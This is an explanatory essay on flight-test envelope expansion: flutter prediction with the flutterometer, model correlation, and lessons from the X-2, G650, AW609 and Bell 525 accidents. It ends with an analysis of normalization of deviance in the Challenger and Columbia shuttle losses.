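*Flight Testing with the Flutterometer* (Lind, 2003) describes a tool that starts from a computer model of the aircraft. Engineers shake the aircraft at a test point and compare its response with the model's prediction. If the two differ, they let the model's stiffness, damping, air forces and sensor readings vary until the range of possible responses covers the measured one. The tool then calculates the lowest speed at which any version of the model within that range would flutter.

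At one test point, the flutterometer had to allow for errors of 4 per cent in stiffness, 2 per cent in air forces and 73 per cent in structural damping. The damping error was the largest, but the flutter speed depended much more on stiffness and air forces. The model alone predicted flutter at 445 knots, and the worst case with these errors was 405 knots. The flutterometer calculated that worst case from a single test point, whereas a damping trend needs several.

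### A wing flown until it broke

Teams had used several prediction methods on real aircraft but rarely flew near the flutter speed, so nobody could tell how accurate the predictions were. NASA therefore built an expendable wing, the Aerostructures Test Wing, which was 18 inches long, weighed 2.66 pounds and had a hollow boom at its tip. It was made of fibreglass, foam and carbon fibre, with no metal structure that might endanger the F-15 fighter carrying it under its fuselage.

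Flat electrical actuators on the wing's skin shook it at frequencies from 5 to 35 cycles a second, while strain gauges and accelerometers recorded the response. At each test point, the pilot held the F-15's speed while engineers recorded the wing's response to 30 seconds of turbulence and then 60 seconds of shaking. The pilot then accelerated to the next point. The team flew 21 points between 10,000 and 20,000 feet in spring 2001. The wing fluttered and broke at Mach 0.83 and 10,000 feet, at about 460 knots equivalent airspeed (the speed that would give the same dynamic pressure at sea level).

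Lind compared the flutterometer with four methods that relied on flight data alone. Two were the damping trend and the Zimmerman–Weissenburger margin. The third used the outline of the decaying vibration, which shrinks more slowly as damping falls. The fourth, an autoregressive moving-average (ARMA) model, estimated stability from the wing's response to turbulence. For each Mach number, the methods used data from up to three altitudes to predict the flutter speed in feet per second:

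| Method | Mach 0.55 | Mach 0.65 | Mach 0.80 | Mach 0.80 as equivalent airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damping trend | 664 | No valid result | 882 | 495 knots |
| Outline of the decay | 732 | No valid result | 884 | 500 knots |
| Zimmerman–Weissenburger | No valid result | No valid result | 870 | 460 knots |
| ARMA model | 591 | 2,867 | 886 | 505 knots |
| Flutterometer | 652 | 741 | 852 | 415 knots |
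| "True" speed | 660 | 749 | 871 | 465 knots |

The "true" speeds should be read with some caution, because the wing broke only once. The value near Mach 0.80 comes from that event, and Lind took the others from the model.

The last column converts the Mach 0.80 predictions to rounded equivalent airspeeds in a standard atmosphere. These range from 11 per cent too low to 9 per cent too high, although all five predictions are within about 2 per cent of the correct value in feet per second. The errors differ because an aircraft's speed through the air at a fixed Mach number depends only on the air's temperature, so a small difference in feet per second can mean thousands of feet of altitude and a large difference in dynamic pressure. Three of the four data-based predictions are too high, which is the dangerous direction.

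The data-based methods did better when Lind used all the points flown so far, regardless of Mach number. Below 350 knots, their predictions were still scattered and showed no trend that a team could safely trust. At higher speeds, they converged on the correct 460 knots. The damping trend and the Zimmerman–Weissenburger margin did particularly well.

The wing's damping gave no sign of flutter until about 350 knots, and the two frequencies did not clearly approach each other until just before flutter. Six of the 21 points gave no usable damping value because the bending mode barely showed up in the data.

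After the first test point, the flutterometer's estimate stayed near 405 knots, about 12 per cent below the true flutter speed of 460 knots. The estimate erred on the safe side, but it would have restricted the aircraft more than necessary. With a 15 per cent margin, the aircraft could fly at up to 400 knots based on the true flutter speed, but only 352 knots based on the estimate.

This caution was partly luck, because the model's predicted flutter speed was already too low and the tool's worst case is always lower than the model's prediction. Lind acknowledges that the test would have been more valuable with an accurate model. If the prediction had been much too high, and the error had not shown up at low speed, the worst case might have been too high as well.

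Lind suggests starting with the flutterometer and relying more on the data-based methods as the aircraft approaches the predicted speed. This seems reasonable for the test wing, although a real aircraft has many more modes. It also means that the team flies past one method's warning because it now trusts another more. A team that plans to do this should probably agree beforehand how small the steps will be from then on and what evidence will justify each one.

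### Sudden losses of damping

The test wing broke while accelerating to its next test point, a few knots above the last one, where engineers had taken good data. Kehoe had called acceleration between test points the most critical part of a flutter test. Engineers calculated damping only at steady points. In between, they watched the raw vibration on paper charts and relied on experience to notice anything wrong.

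He also warned that an aircraft can go from stable to unstable within a few knots, and doubted that the methods of 1995 could predict such a change in time. Shorter steps narrow the gap between the points where damping is calculated, but damping can still drop suddenly within a step. To guarantee that a step is safe, a team would need to know how fast damping can change.

In two of Kehoe's cases, the warning came in time. Engineers testing a KC-135 tanker with upturned wing tips saw two vibration modes, at 2.6 and 3.0 cycles a second, begin to combine. The damping fell gradually, and the team stopped when it was no longer safe to continue. In an F-16 carrying missiles, bombs and fuel tanks under its wings, damping fell in almost a straight line as its speed rose. Engineers extended the line to predict the speed at which the aircraft would become unstable, and the prediction was close.

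The F-16 could fly safely to zero damping because its vibration grew only to a limited size, so it is a good check on the method but not a typical case. Damping also fell slowly in both aircraft, which is when a damping trend should work best. Their results are therefore little evidence of how well the method would work on an aircraft whose damping drops suddenly.

More test points help, but they require more flights. Kehoe reports that the F-14 fighter needed 489 shaking runs to clear its basic envelope. Computers shortened the time at each point, but the total time still rose because engineers analysed more data and more complicated aircraft needed more points. Kehoe wanted software that would calculate damping continuously, so that engineers would have an estimate while the aircraft accelerated.

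Until then, engineers had to choose what to watch. Norton advises them to follow both modes that may combine, because typically only one loses damping quickly. The largest vibration on the chart may not be the dangerous one, since a mode that is hard to excite can have very little damping and still vibrate only slightly.

If flutter starts, the engineer watching the response should be able to tell the pilot directly to stop. The pilot then reduces power and raises the nose slightly to slow down. Slowing down can itself cause trouble. During early tests of the KC-135, the fin began to flutter, and the vibration grew when the pilot raised panels on the wings to slow the aircraft. The fin swung through 24 to 36 inches for 46 seconds before the aircraft had slowed enough, according to Norton.

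### Correcting the model between flights

Loads tests follow the same cycle of prediction, flight and correction, but engineers have more time to react. In Norton's account, engineers first load the structure on the ground to the design limit, the greatest load they expect in service, and use the results to improve the model. The aircraft then flies to 80 per cent of that limit. If the measured loads match the predictions poorly, engineers may have to correct the model before the aircraft flies to 100 per cent. Flying to the full limit normally also requires a ground test to 150 per cent of it.

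Engineers convert their measurements to a standard aircraft weight before comparing them, because a 4 g turn at 18,000 pounds needs the same lift as a 3.6 g turn at 20,000 pounds. They also plot two loads against each other, such as bending and twisting, because a wing might be within its limit for each but not for both together.

Engineers need to correct the model, but once they have adjusted it to fit a flight, its agreement with that flight is no longer evidence that it is right. The quadratic in the earlier example has three adjustable numbers, so it would have passed exactly through the three damping values whatever they were. A model of a whole aircraft has many more adjustable numbers.

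Suppose the bending load at the root of a wing is 8 per cent higher than predicted. Engineers could correct the model by increasing the lift along the whole wing or by moving some of it towards the tip. Either change can reproduce the measurement, but the two corrected models may predict different loads at a higher speed. A second gauge that measures the total upward force at the root could show which correction is right, because moving lift towards the tip would leave that force unchanged.

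The best check of a corrected model is a test point that engineers did not use to correct it. This can be the next point the team flies or an earlier one they held back. Each adjustment should also have a physical reason. If the model fits the flight data only after engineers make the modeled wing much stiffer than the real one measured on the ground, they have probably corrected the wrong thing.

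A model that matches ground measurements can still fail to match flight, as happened with the Aerostructures Test Wing. The wing's first computer model could not reproduce both the frequencies and the shapes of the vibrations measured on the ground, and small changes in mass greatly changed the predicted flutter speed. Lind therefore used a second model, built partly from the ground measurements, that reproduced them accurately. It still could not reproduce the response in flight without the extra uncertainty that the flutterometer added.

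Fixing a known fault does not show that the next point is safe either. AGARD's *Advanced Aeroservoelastic Testing and Data Analysis* (1995), the record of a NATO research meeting, summarises tests of an unmanned research aircraft called HATT-X. One of its canards, the small wings near the nose, fluttered and broke in a wind tunnel at about Mach 0.75. Engineers made a stiffer canard with better-balanced weight. In flight, the new canard developed large vertical oscillations and then broke.

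The aircraft may also change while the team is correcting the model. On the X-29, an experimental jet with forward-swept wings, rubber-like material filled the gap between each canard and the fuselage. Norton reports that the material wore away during the flutter tests and the frequency at which the canard rotated went up. A model that matched the aircraft at the start of the tests would have been slightly wrong by the end.

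### Flying past the flutter speed under active control

On some aircraft, a computer supplies part of the damping. Sensors detect a vibration and the computer moves the control surfaces to oppose it. Norton mentions that such a system on the F/A-18 fighter used the ailerons to suppress a wing oscillation of 5 to 6 cycles a second when the aircraft carried certain loads.

Engineers flew the X-56A, an unpiloted NASA research aircraft with very flexible wings, past the speed at which it would have fluttered without active control. Damping measured in such a flight reflects the wing and the control system together, so it can be adequate even though the wing alone would be unstable.

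Norton recommends flutter tests with any such system both on and off, in case it is masking a problem. Below the flutter speed of the uncontrolled aircraft, comparing the two results shows how much damping the system provides. Above that speed, switching the system off could destroy the aircraft, so the team has to estimate the uncontrolled behaviour from a model and from slower flights.

Delay also limits how well the control system can damp vibration. At 5 cycles a second, one cycle lasts 200 milliseconds. A force that opposes the wing's movement at the right moment adds damping. If it arrives 50 milliseconds late, it acts like extra stiffness and adds no damping. If it arrives 100 milliseconds late, it pushes the wing the way it is already moving and strengthens the vibration. For an aircraft like the X-56A, the team therefore needs to know both the margin in knots and how much extra delay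 the control system can tolerate at each speed.

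## Why have step-by-step test programmes still ended in accidents?

Poor measuring equipment probably contributed to the loss of the Ju 90 in 1938. Later teams had better equipment, but some also lost an aircraft and its crew while expanding the flight envelope in steps. For four of these accidents, involving a rocket plane, a business jet, a tiltrotor and a helicopter, historians or investigators recorded enough to compare what the team expected with what happened.

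### Bell X-2, September 1956

The X-2 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that began each flight by dropping from a B-50 bomber. The US Air Force was flying it before handing it over to the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor, and increased its speed quickly. All-Aero's *Bell X-2* (2024), a secondary history, says the aircraft first flew supersonically on 25 April 1956, passed Mach 2 less than a month later and was close to Mach 3 by mid-summer.

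NACA expected to receive the X-2 in mid-September. According to NASA, the Air Force asked for two more months so that another pilot, Captain Milburn Apt, could try to exceed Mach 3. Apt had never flown a rocket plane. He practised on a ground simulator while the Air Force, NACA and the manufacturer, Bell, agreed on a flight plan.

According to All-Aero, Dick Day of NACA had warned his Air Force colleagues not to push ahead so fast with the X-2. His team's data agreed with wind-tunnel tests in which the aircraft's directional and roll stability deteriorated rapidly near Mach 4.

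According to Merlin's *Starbuster*, Apt flew an almost perfect profile on 27 September and reached Mach 3.196. He was still above Mach 3 when he began an abrupt turn back towards base. The aircraft started to roll, each roll worse than the last, and tumbled out of control. Apt separated the escape capsule but lost consciousness before he could bail out, and died when the capsule hit the ground.

NASA attributes the loss of control to inertial coupling. Most of a slender aircraft's mass lies along its fuselage, so in a fast roll the nose and tail tend to swing outwards, which turns some of the roll into pitch and yaw. The tail surfaces normally hold the aircraft straight, but they become less effective at high Mach numbers. As a rough rule, the aircraft diverges if it rolls more times per second than its nose would naturally swing from side to side. That natural frequency varies with the square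 root of directional stability, so if stability halves, the safe roll rate falls by about 30 per cent.

The last step in speed was fairly small, from nearly Mach 3 to Mach 3.2, but it was a much larger step for the pilot, whose first rocket flight was also the fastest anyone had made. Apt was in control at Mach 3.2 while he flew straight, so the build-up in speed had worked. But the programme had not built up turning in the same way, and nobody had ever turned an aircraft at that speed. The warning could also have misled anyone who took Mach 4 as the threshold for danger. Mach 3.2 was well below that, but a turn needs more stability than straight flight.

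It is unclear why Apt turned so early. *Bell X-2* (2009), an unsourced post on the blog The Inventions of Men, suggests that slow instruments may have shown too low a speed, or that he feared straying too far from the landing site. It also says that Chuck Yeager had experienced inertial coupling in another rocket plane, the X-1A, nearly three years earlier, and recovered because he knew that type of aircraft well. If so, the danger was already known when Apt flew, and the choice of pilot mattered.

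The accident ended the programme, and NACA never received the aircraft. NASA credits it with lessons about the design of supersonic aircraft, including how to deal with inertial coupling.

### Gulfstream G650, April 2011

The G650 crashed at the low-speed edge of its envelope during a take-off test at Roswell, New Mexico. Two pilots and two flight test engineers died. *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, describes how the team explained away several warnings.

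Gulfstream had guaranteed that the jet could take off in about 6,000 feet. To show this, pilots flew take-offs with one engine at idle and tried to be at a target speed, called V2, by a height of 35 feet. A lower V2 requires less runway but brings the aircraft closer to a stall.

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, becomes too large. Near the ground, a wing produces more lift at a given angle but stalls at a smaller one. Gulfstream predicted that the G650, with the flap setting used in the accident, would stall at 14.7 degrees in free air. Its engineers first subtracted 2 degrees for the effect of the ground, based on wind-tunnel tests and earlier aircraft. In March 2011 the lead flight test engineer reduced this correction to 1.6 degrees, apparently after misinterpreting some flight data. That put the predicted stall near the ground at 13.1 degrees,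 but the wing actually stalled there at about 11.2 degrees.

The stall warning relied on the same prediction. The software that would prevent stalls was unfinished, so pilots depended on a device that shakes the control column and on a marker on their displays. The shaker had been interrupting tests, and in March Gulfstream raised its setting to 12.3 degrees. At that setting, the shaker would start 1.1 degrees after the wing had stalled, though engineers thought it would start 0.8 degrees before.

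Two earlier flights could have revealed the error. On 16 November 2010 the aircraft rolled 8 degrees to the right just after lift-off. The team decided that the pilot had raised the nose too far, and repeated the test immediately. On 14 March 2011 the aircraft did the same thing with another pilot. The pilots blamed a stall, and the lead engineer also worried that it was one. But the angle of attack had reached only 11.5 degrees, and the aircraft was not predicted to stall below 13, so the engineer and a senior pilot ruled out a stall. They blamed sideslip, made worse because the yaw damper was switched off.

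When a measurement disagreed with the model, the team trusted the model and rejected the correct explanation, which is the reverse of how model correlation should work. Analysis after the accident showed that the wing had stalled on both flights, at angles of attack of 11.6 and 11 degrees. The NTSB concluded that data from these flights were enough to work out the real stall angle. Gulfstream had thoroughly analysed similar rolls on two earlier aircraft, but one of those had scraped a wingtip on the runway and the other had landed hard, whereas the G650 had recovered both times without damage.

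The target speeds were also wrong. Gulfstream set V2 at the legal minimum, 1.13 times the stall speed, then worked backwards to the lift-off speed using a method from one earlier aircraft and speed differences from another. It did not simulate whether the G650 could achieve the result. On the day of the accident, all 11 completed take-offs exceeded the target speed by 4 to 12 knots. The team looked for a better way to raise the nose instead of questioning the targets, and each change brought the nose up sooner or further.

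The team also had a stop criterion. At a briefing the day before, the lead engineer said that the crew should abandon a take-off if the nose reached 11 degrees during the initial part of it. He did not specify how long that part lasted, and the test cards did not include the limit. Two runs before the accident, the nose reached 11 degrees half a second after lift-off, and the engineer told the pilot that the pitch was better.

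On the final run, the pilot raised the nose past the 9-degree target without pausing. The right wing stalled about a tenth of a second after the nose passed 11 degrees, and the control column did not shake to warn of the stall until 1.7 seconds later. The right wingtip hit the runway, and the aircraft slid into a concrete structure and caught fire. Even if everyone had understood the 11-degree limit the same way, it would still have been too close to the real stall for the pilot to react in time.

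Gulfstream had rated the test as high risk, but its hazard analysis did not list a low-altitude stall or an uncommanded roll, although the aircraft had already had two uncommanded rolls. The NTSB also criticised the company for keeping to an aggressive schedule without enough technical oversight. Gulfstream wanted certification by the third quarter of 2011, and people were reluctant to raise problems that could slow the programme.

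Gulfstream suspended these tests until the end of 2011. It raised V2 for the accident conditions from 135 to 150 knots. At the higher speed, the wing needs a lift coefficient about 19 per cent lower to carry the same weight. The company also increased take-off thrust by 5 per cent to offset some of the extra runway needed at the higher speeds. The stall warning now accounts for height above the ground. Engineers run a simulation at the test site and stop testing if the aircraft behaves differently from the simulation and they can't explain why. The NTSB recommended an audit of Gulfstream's safety management and asked the Federal Aviation Administration and the Flight Test Safety Committee to develop guidance for other manufacturers.

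### AgustaWestland AW609, October 2015

The AW609 is a tiltrotor, an aircraft whose two large wingtip rotors point upwards for take-off and tilt forwards to act as propellers. A prototype broke up over northern Italy on 30 October 2015, killing both pilots. The main account is the final report by ANSV, Italy's air safety investigation agency, *Accident occurred to the AgustaWestland AW609 aircraft registration marks N609AG*.

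The programme's pilots had flown more than 1,300 hours of tests since 2003, including over 100 test conditions at dive speeds. But the manufacturer had since given the aircraft a smaller fin and a more tapered rear fuselage. The wind-tunnel tests, from 1997, used the old shape, and for the new one engineers relied on computer models and a series of flights. The prototype had flown at up to 285 knots with the new tail, and neither the flights nor the analysis showed any difference in behaviour within the permitted range of sideslip, the angle between where an aircraft points and where it is moving.

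The plan for the accident flight was to dive, hold 293 knots, shake the aircraft very slightly by moving the rotor controls, and then climb. This was a step of about 6 per cent in dynamic pressure from 285 knots. But the first dive reached 303 knots, a step of about 13 per cent, and the second reached 295. Neither dive caused control problems.

The same prototype had an earlier accident in July 2014, when it exceeded its 2.5 g limit in a tight turn and its right wing stalled. The aircraft slipped sideways, and the right rotor tilted so far that its blades touched the wing. The pilots made an emergency landing and both survived. Afterwards the manufacturer restricted the envelope and gave the crew and the control room a new indicator of how much of the available yaw control the automatic trim was using. Between 0.7 and 1, an amber message appeared, but the crew did not have to act. Above 1,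 the message turned red, and the crew had to end the test unless the aircraft was in straight and level flight.

The third dive began during a left turn. Slight oscillations in roll and yaw started about 4 seconds into the recorded test. At 21 seconds the pilot remarked on them, and at 26 the other pilot said it was OK. The trim message was amber from about 24 to 30 seconds. The flying pilot asked his colleague to wait before shaking the aircraft, and used the stick and then the pedals to try to stop the oscillations, but they grew. The right rotor hit the wing at 33 seconds. Sideslip had reached 10.5 degrees, against a limit of 4 degrees at 293 knots.

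The pilot was using normal techniques. 50SKYSHADES's *AW609 interim accident report released* explains that when he corrected the roll, the flight control software added yaw to compensate for an aerodynamic effect that its designers expected. Together, the roll correction and the added yaw strengthened the oscillation.

The simulator had not predicted the oscillations. Engineers had updated it for the new tail and used it to develop the control software. After the accident, investigators ran it with the same software and flight conditions, and the oscillations still did not appear. They could produce something similar only by changing the simulated aerodynamics until they no longer matched the real aircraft. ANSV, as quoted in Grams Luftfartsblogg's *Hybrid AW609 havarirapport er ute* (2017), named three factors: the oscillations, control software that could not keep the aircraft under control,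 and a simulator that failed to "foresee the event in any way".

Model correlation had not exposed the fault because the model matched the aircraft everywhere the team had compared them. ANSV's *Tronzano Vercellese (VC), AW609 registration marks N609AG* (2016), an interim statement published during the investigation, came with safety recommendations.

### Bell 525, July 2016

The Bell 525 team in Texas was testing how the helicopter handled the loss of one of its two engines. The pilots would reduce the engines' combined power to that of a single engine, wait about a second, and then lower the collective, the control that sets the angle of all the rotor blades together. This would let the rotor speed up again, with a target of 103 per cent of its normal speed.

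The build-up in speed was orderly. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* lists successful tests at 102, 131, 145, 155, 160, 165 and 175 knots on the same day, before the last test at 185 knots, the maximum permitted speed. Engineers on the ground watched the data, and a second helicopter flew nearby. The test would end if rotor speed fell below 86 per cent.

Each step also changed how long the crew took to bring the rotor back to its target speed, which was not on the test card. They took 3.4 seconds at 102 knots but 13 seconds at 175 knots. Bell's test pilots later said the crew were probably gentler with the collective at higher speeds, to avoid making the rotor spin too fast or damaging the transmission. This caution kept the helicopter at low rotor speed for longer.

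At 185 knots the rotor slowed to 91 per cent. The crew stopped lowering the collective earlier than before, and the rotor settled at about 92 per cent. This was inside the green band on their display, which ran from 90 to 100 per cent. Bell had copied the band from another helicopter, the Bell 429, which had flown at similar rotor speeds for about 20 seconds without trouble. Nobody had tested continuous flight in this band on the 525 with one engine out.

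After 6 or 7 seconds, the helicopter began to shake about six times a second. Neighbouring rotor blades were moving together and apart like scissors. The shaking moved the pilot's arm and with it the collective lever, which fed more vibration into the rotor. The system that steadies the helicopter in gusts also responded and made the shaking worse. By 10 seconds, the vibration at the pilot's seat exceeded 1 g, though it had never exceeded 0.3 g in earlier tests. It later peaked at about 3 g.

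An engineer called "knock it off" about 12 seconds into the test, and the test director relayed the call by radio. The crew did not reply. At about 21 seconds, the rotor blades hit the tail boom and the helicopter broke up, killing both pilots.

The 86 per cent limit gave no warning because the vibration started at 92. The other protections were also weak:

- The production software restored full power automatically if the rotor fell below 90 per cent. Bell had removed this feature for the tests because it would have interrupted some of them, and thought a lower threshold unnecessary in such a controlled setting.
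- The specification required a unique sound for low rotor speed, but the team had not installed it. The crew heard a general warning tone that could mean at least 21 other things.
- The displays still worked, but the shaking probably made them impossible to read.

The NTSB found that Bell had not predicted the vibration. Bell's model of how the structure, controls and air forces interact did not include the scissors motion, and engineers had never measured how vertical shaking would move a pilot's hand on the new type of collective. The scissors motion had appeared in two earlier tests, in hard turns at 145 to 152 knots, but had died away quickly. Most engineers told investigators that managers had not put undue pressure on them.

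Vertical's *‘Severe vibrations’ caused in-flight breakup of Bell 525 prototype during OEI tests* reported that Bell did not fly the 525 again for more than a year. Bell added a filter to the collective, changed the filter in the steadying system, corrected its model and tested pilots on a shaking platform. It also appointed a safety officer and began recording cockpit sound. It planned to restore an automatic return to full power, install the unique warning sound, and test rotor speeds from 95 to 100 per cent with one engine out. The NTSB recommended better recording on test flights and urged Bell to share its lessons with other manufacturers, according to AVweb's *NTSB Cites Adverse Feedback Loops In Bell Crash*.

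### Did the teams fail to follow the method?

| Aircraft | Evidence beforehand | Main protection | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-2 | Wind-tunnel data showing falling stability | Simulator practice and an agreed flight plan | Build-up in turning and in the pilot's experience |
| G650 | Two rolls with no proper explanation; take-offs always too fast | Stall warning based on a wrong stall angle | Model correlation and the stop criterion |
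| AW609 | Rotor strike in 2014, but no trouble in the first two dives | Simulator and a trim warning | Prediction, and stopping for unexplained behaviour |
| Bell 525 | Slower recoveries at higher speeds; brief vibration in earlier turns | Minimum rotor speed of 86 per cent | Choice of variables, and automatic protection |

These accidents are arguably no evidence against the method, because the teams did not follow it. This is true of the G650. The NTSB cites a US Naval Test Pilot School manual under which testers must stop after an unexpected result until they have analysed and explained it. Gulfstream would probably have found the real stall angle if it had done this in November 2010 or March 2011. The argument mostly holds for the X-2 too, because a novice flew it to a record speed under a deadline and after a warning, although the only source for the warning is one secondary history.

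That explanation only partly fits the Bell 525 accident. The team could have kept the automatic protection and installed the warning sound, and the NTSB thought either might have helped the crew. But Bell did increase airspeed in small steps, compare its data and set a limit. The danger came from combining high airspeed with a low rotor speed that everyone expected to last only briefly. A Bell control engineer told investigators that the team could have tested low rotor speeds at low airspeed first and worked up from there. He added that nobody had done this before, because earlier helicopters could not control rotor speed so precisely and the analysis of the time could not predict such an event.

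Small steps protect a team only in the variables it has chosen to step through. If six variables matter and each has four values worth testing, there are 4,096 combinations. A team can test only a small share of these (the Bell crew was flying its 51st test point of the day), so it uses its model to decide which ones are safe to omit.

The argument is weakest for the AW609. More simulation would not have helped, because the simulator could not reproduce the oscillation even when investigators knew what to look for. Two dives on the same flight had gone well, and the first was faster than the planned test point. More small steps up to 293 knots might also have gone well. A wind-tunnel test of the new tail might have shown something, but it is impossible to tell from ANSV's account.

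In the three later accidents, the protection also contained the model's error. A protection based on the same model as the prediction is likely to fail where the prediction does. Gulfstream set its stall warning using the wrong stall angle, AgustaWestland developed its control software on the simulator that could not reproduce the oscillation, and Bell designed its filters without expecting the scissors motion. *Crash Probe Points to Fly-By-Wire Modeling Issues* (McKenna, 2017) linked the two rotorcraft accidents soon after the Italian report came out and pointed out that the AW609's simulations differed from its real behaviour.

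Testers need to know less about the danger in advance if they stop for any departure from predicted or usual behaviour. The AW609 pilot noticed the oscillation 12 seconds before the rotor hit the wing. On the Bell 525, an alarm set at 0.5 g of seat vibration would have sounded at least two seconds before the engineer's call.

Nobody can say whether this would have saved either crew. When investigators forced the AW609 simulator to oscillate, recovery was very difficult. The Bell pilots may not have been able to reach the right switch by the time the shaking was obvious. A stop criterion works only if the aircraft can still recover when the crew acts on it, and neither team could have calculated the last moment when recovery was possible, because its model did not include the danger.

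## What separates a series of approved steps from drift?

An envelope expansion is a series of small steps, and a team approves each one partly because the last went well. Organisations have also drifted towards accidents through small decisions that seemed reasonable to the people who made them. If test teams do something different, we should be able to name the difference and ask whether it would have stopped a programme that drifted.

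### Rasmussen's model

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. The organisation fails financially beyond the first, the workload becomes unacceptable beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. Workers have some freedom in how they do their jobs, so they keep trying small variations. Managers push them towards cheaper methods, and they look for easier ones themselves. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the safety boundary.

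Backup defences can hide this movement. Someone who skips a check usually sees no harm because the other defences still work. How far that person can safely go depends on which defences others have already weakened, and the person probably can't see that.

Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Extra equipment, overloaded lorries and too many passengers had reduced its stability, while a different berth and time pressure had changed how the crew docked. People in separate departments had made these decisions, each trying to run their own part of the business efficiently. A single act was then enough to cause the accident. Rasmussen thinks that if someone had prevented that act, another would very likely have caused an accident later.

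He doubts that wider margins help much, because people adapt and use them up. Safety campaigns work only as long as the pressure continues. He prefers to identify the boundary, make it visible and let people learn to work near it, which is close to what flight testers do.

Rasmussen's model is a diagram and gives no way to measure how far an organisation is from the edge of safe operation. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned it into a computer simulation that reproduced the drift. The simulation shows that the pressures Rasmussen describes could produce drift, but not how often they do in real organisations.

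### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger was lost shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, with all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint, and neither NASA nor the contractor, Morton Thiokol, had expected hot gas to touch them. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how that expectation changed:

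| Date | Damage or event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | Nobody reported it at the next top-level flight review |
| February 1984 | Two primary rings eroded on one flight | NASA accepted more erosion, because Thiokol calculated a maximum of 0.090 inches and a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated damage had sealed in the laboratory |
| January 1985 | Gas got past primary rings, and heat affected a backup ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
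| April 1985 | A primary ring eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed; its backup eroded too | NASA imposed a launch constraint in July, then waived it for every flight |
| December 1985 | Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem | NASA staff marked it closed on 23 January, which managers later called an error |

A member of the Commission suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, that the criteria for flight had loosened as the damage increased. Mulloy agreed, at least for the case where the primary ring had failed to seal.

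In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance. The first decision to accept damage set a precedent. Flights with little or no damage often followed a flight with a damaged ring, which suggested that engineers had fixed the problem. When damage became frequent, it looked like normal behaviour. Each decision made sense to the people making it, and Vaughan does not think they were hiding the problem or knowingly gambling.

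The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the same pattern preceded the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, that year. NASA had come to accept damage from insulating foam that broke off the fuel tank. The Board compared NASA's experience base to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to hold each larger deviation. The report is not fully independent support for Vaughan because, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, she largely wrote the relevant chapter.

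During NASA's drift, engineers measured the damage, calculated a limit and presented their reasons at formal reviews, and officials signed the approvals. A recorded decision is therefore not enough to distinguish envelope expansion from drift.

A better distinction may be how much engineers learn from each step. A flutter test at 340 knots gives a damping value that they can use to predict the next point. A shuttle's safe return showed only that the joint had not failed that time. The shuttle had made 24 safe flights in a row before Challenger's last launch. Even if every launch had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, there would still have been about an 8 per cent chance of a run that long.

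### Fixed limits and limits that move

Suppose a team measures a damping ratio of 0.060 at its first test point, and the ratio then falls by 10 per cent at each step.

| Step | Damping ratio | Fall since the last step | Fall since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 3 | 0.044 | 10 per cent | 27 per cent |
| 6 | 0.032 | 10 per cent | 47 per cent |
| 7 | 0.029 | 10 per cent | 52 per cent |
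| 20 | 0.007 | 10 per cent | 88 per cent |

A rule that allows any change of up to 10 per cent from the last step never stops this series. A floor of 0.030 stops it before the seventh step if the team applies the floor to its prediction. If the team applies the floor only to measurements, it will fly the seventh point and find out afterwards that the value is below the floor.

The relative rule is still useful. If damping fell by a constant 0.006 at each step, the second fall would be 11 per cent, and the rule would require the team to stop at 0.048. A test card could reasonably include both rules, the relative one to detect damping that falls by a growing percentage and the floor to detect a decline at a steady percentage.

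The floor also has to stay fixed. After the sixth step, someone might point out that 0.030 is twice the minimum in the US military standard and suggest lowering the floor by 10 per cent, to 0.027. The team could then fly the seventh point. If it lowered the floor by the same proportion before each later step, it would be following the 10 per cent rule again. NASA's erosion limit rose in much the same way, from zero to 0.090 inches.

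A limit can also weaken when people change what they count. The physicist Richard Feynman gives an example from the shuttle's main engines in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report. The original rule allowed an engine to run for a certain time only if two sample engines had each run for twice as long without failing. Engineers then found cracks in a pump's turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA made 1,375 seconds the new limit, which removed the factor of two.

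The last inspection that found no cracks was at 1,100 seconds, so half the proven time would have been 550 seconds. People defending the new limit pointed to one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, but two others that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. They also argued that only a broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman accepted that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but he did not think anyone had shown this. A fixed limit therefore needs a fixed definition of failure and a fixed way of measuring it.

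### Predictions and unexplained anomalies

NASA had recorded a prediction before the 0.171-inch erosion, which was nearly twice the predicted maximum. On a flight-test card, a difference that large would normally stop the expansion. Mulloy's team concluded that the ring had been faulty from the start and that the leak check had missed the fault because putty in the joint held the test pressure. Future checks would use 200 pounds per square inch instead of 100.

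This explanation was plausible, but Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that if the analysis was wrong for this kind of joint, it was suspect for the others too. The higher test pressure also tended to blow holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage to the nozzle joints rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 per cent.

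The prediction was also weaker than it looked. Feynman found that part of the erosion model was a curve fitted to data from a similar material, and that some measurements were twice as high as the curve and others half as high. The original prediction was no erosion, but NASA compared new damage with a model it had adopted after accepting the first damage. Writing predictions down helps only if the team keeps the first one and tests each revision separately.

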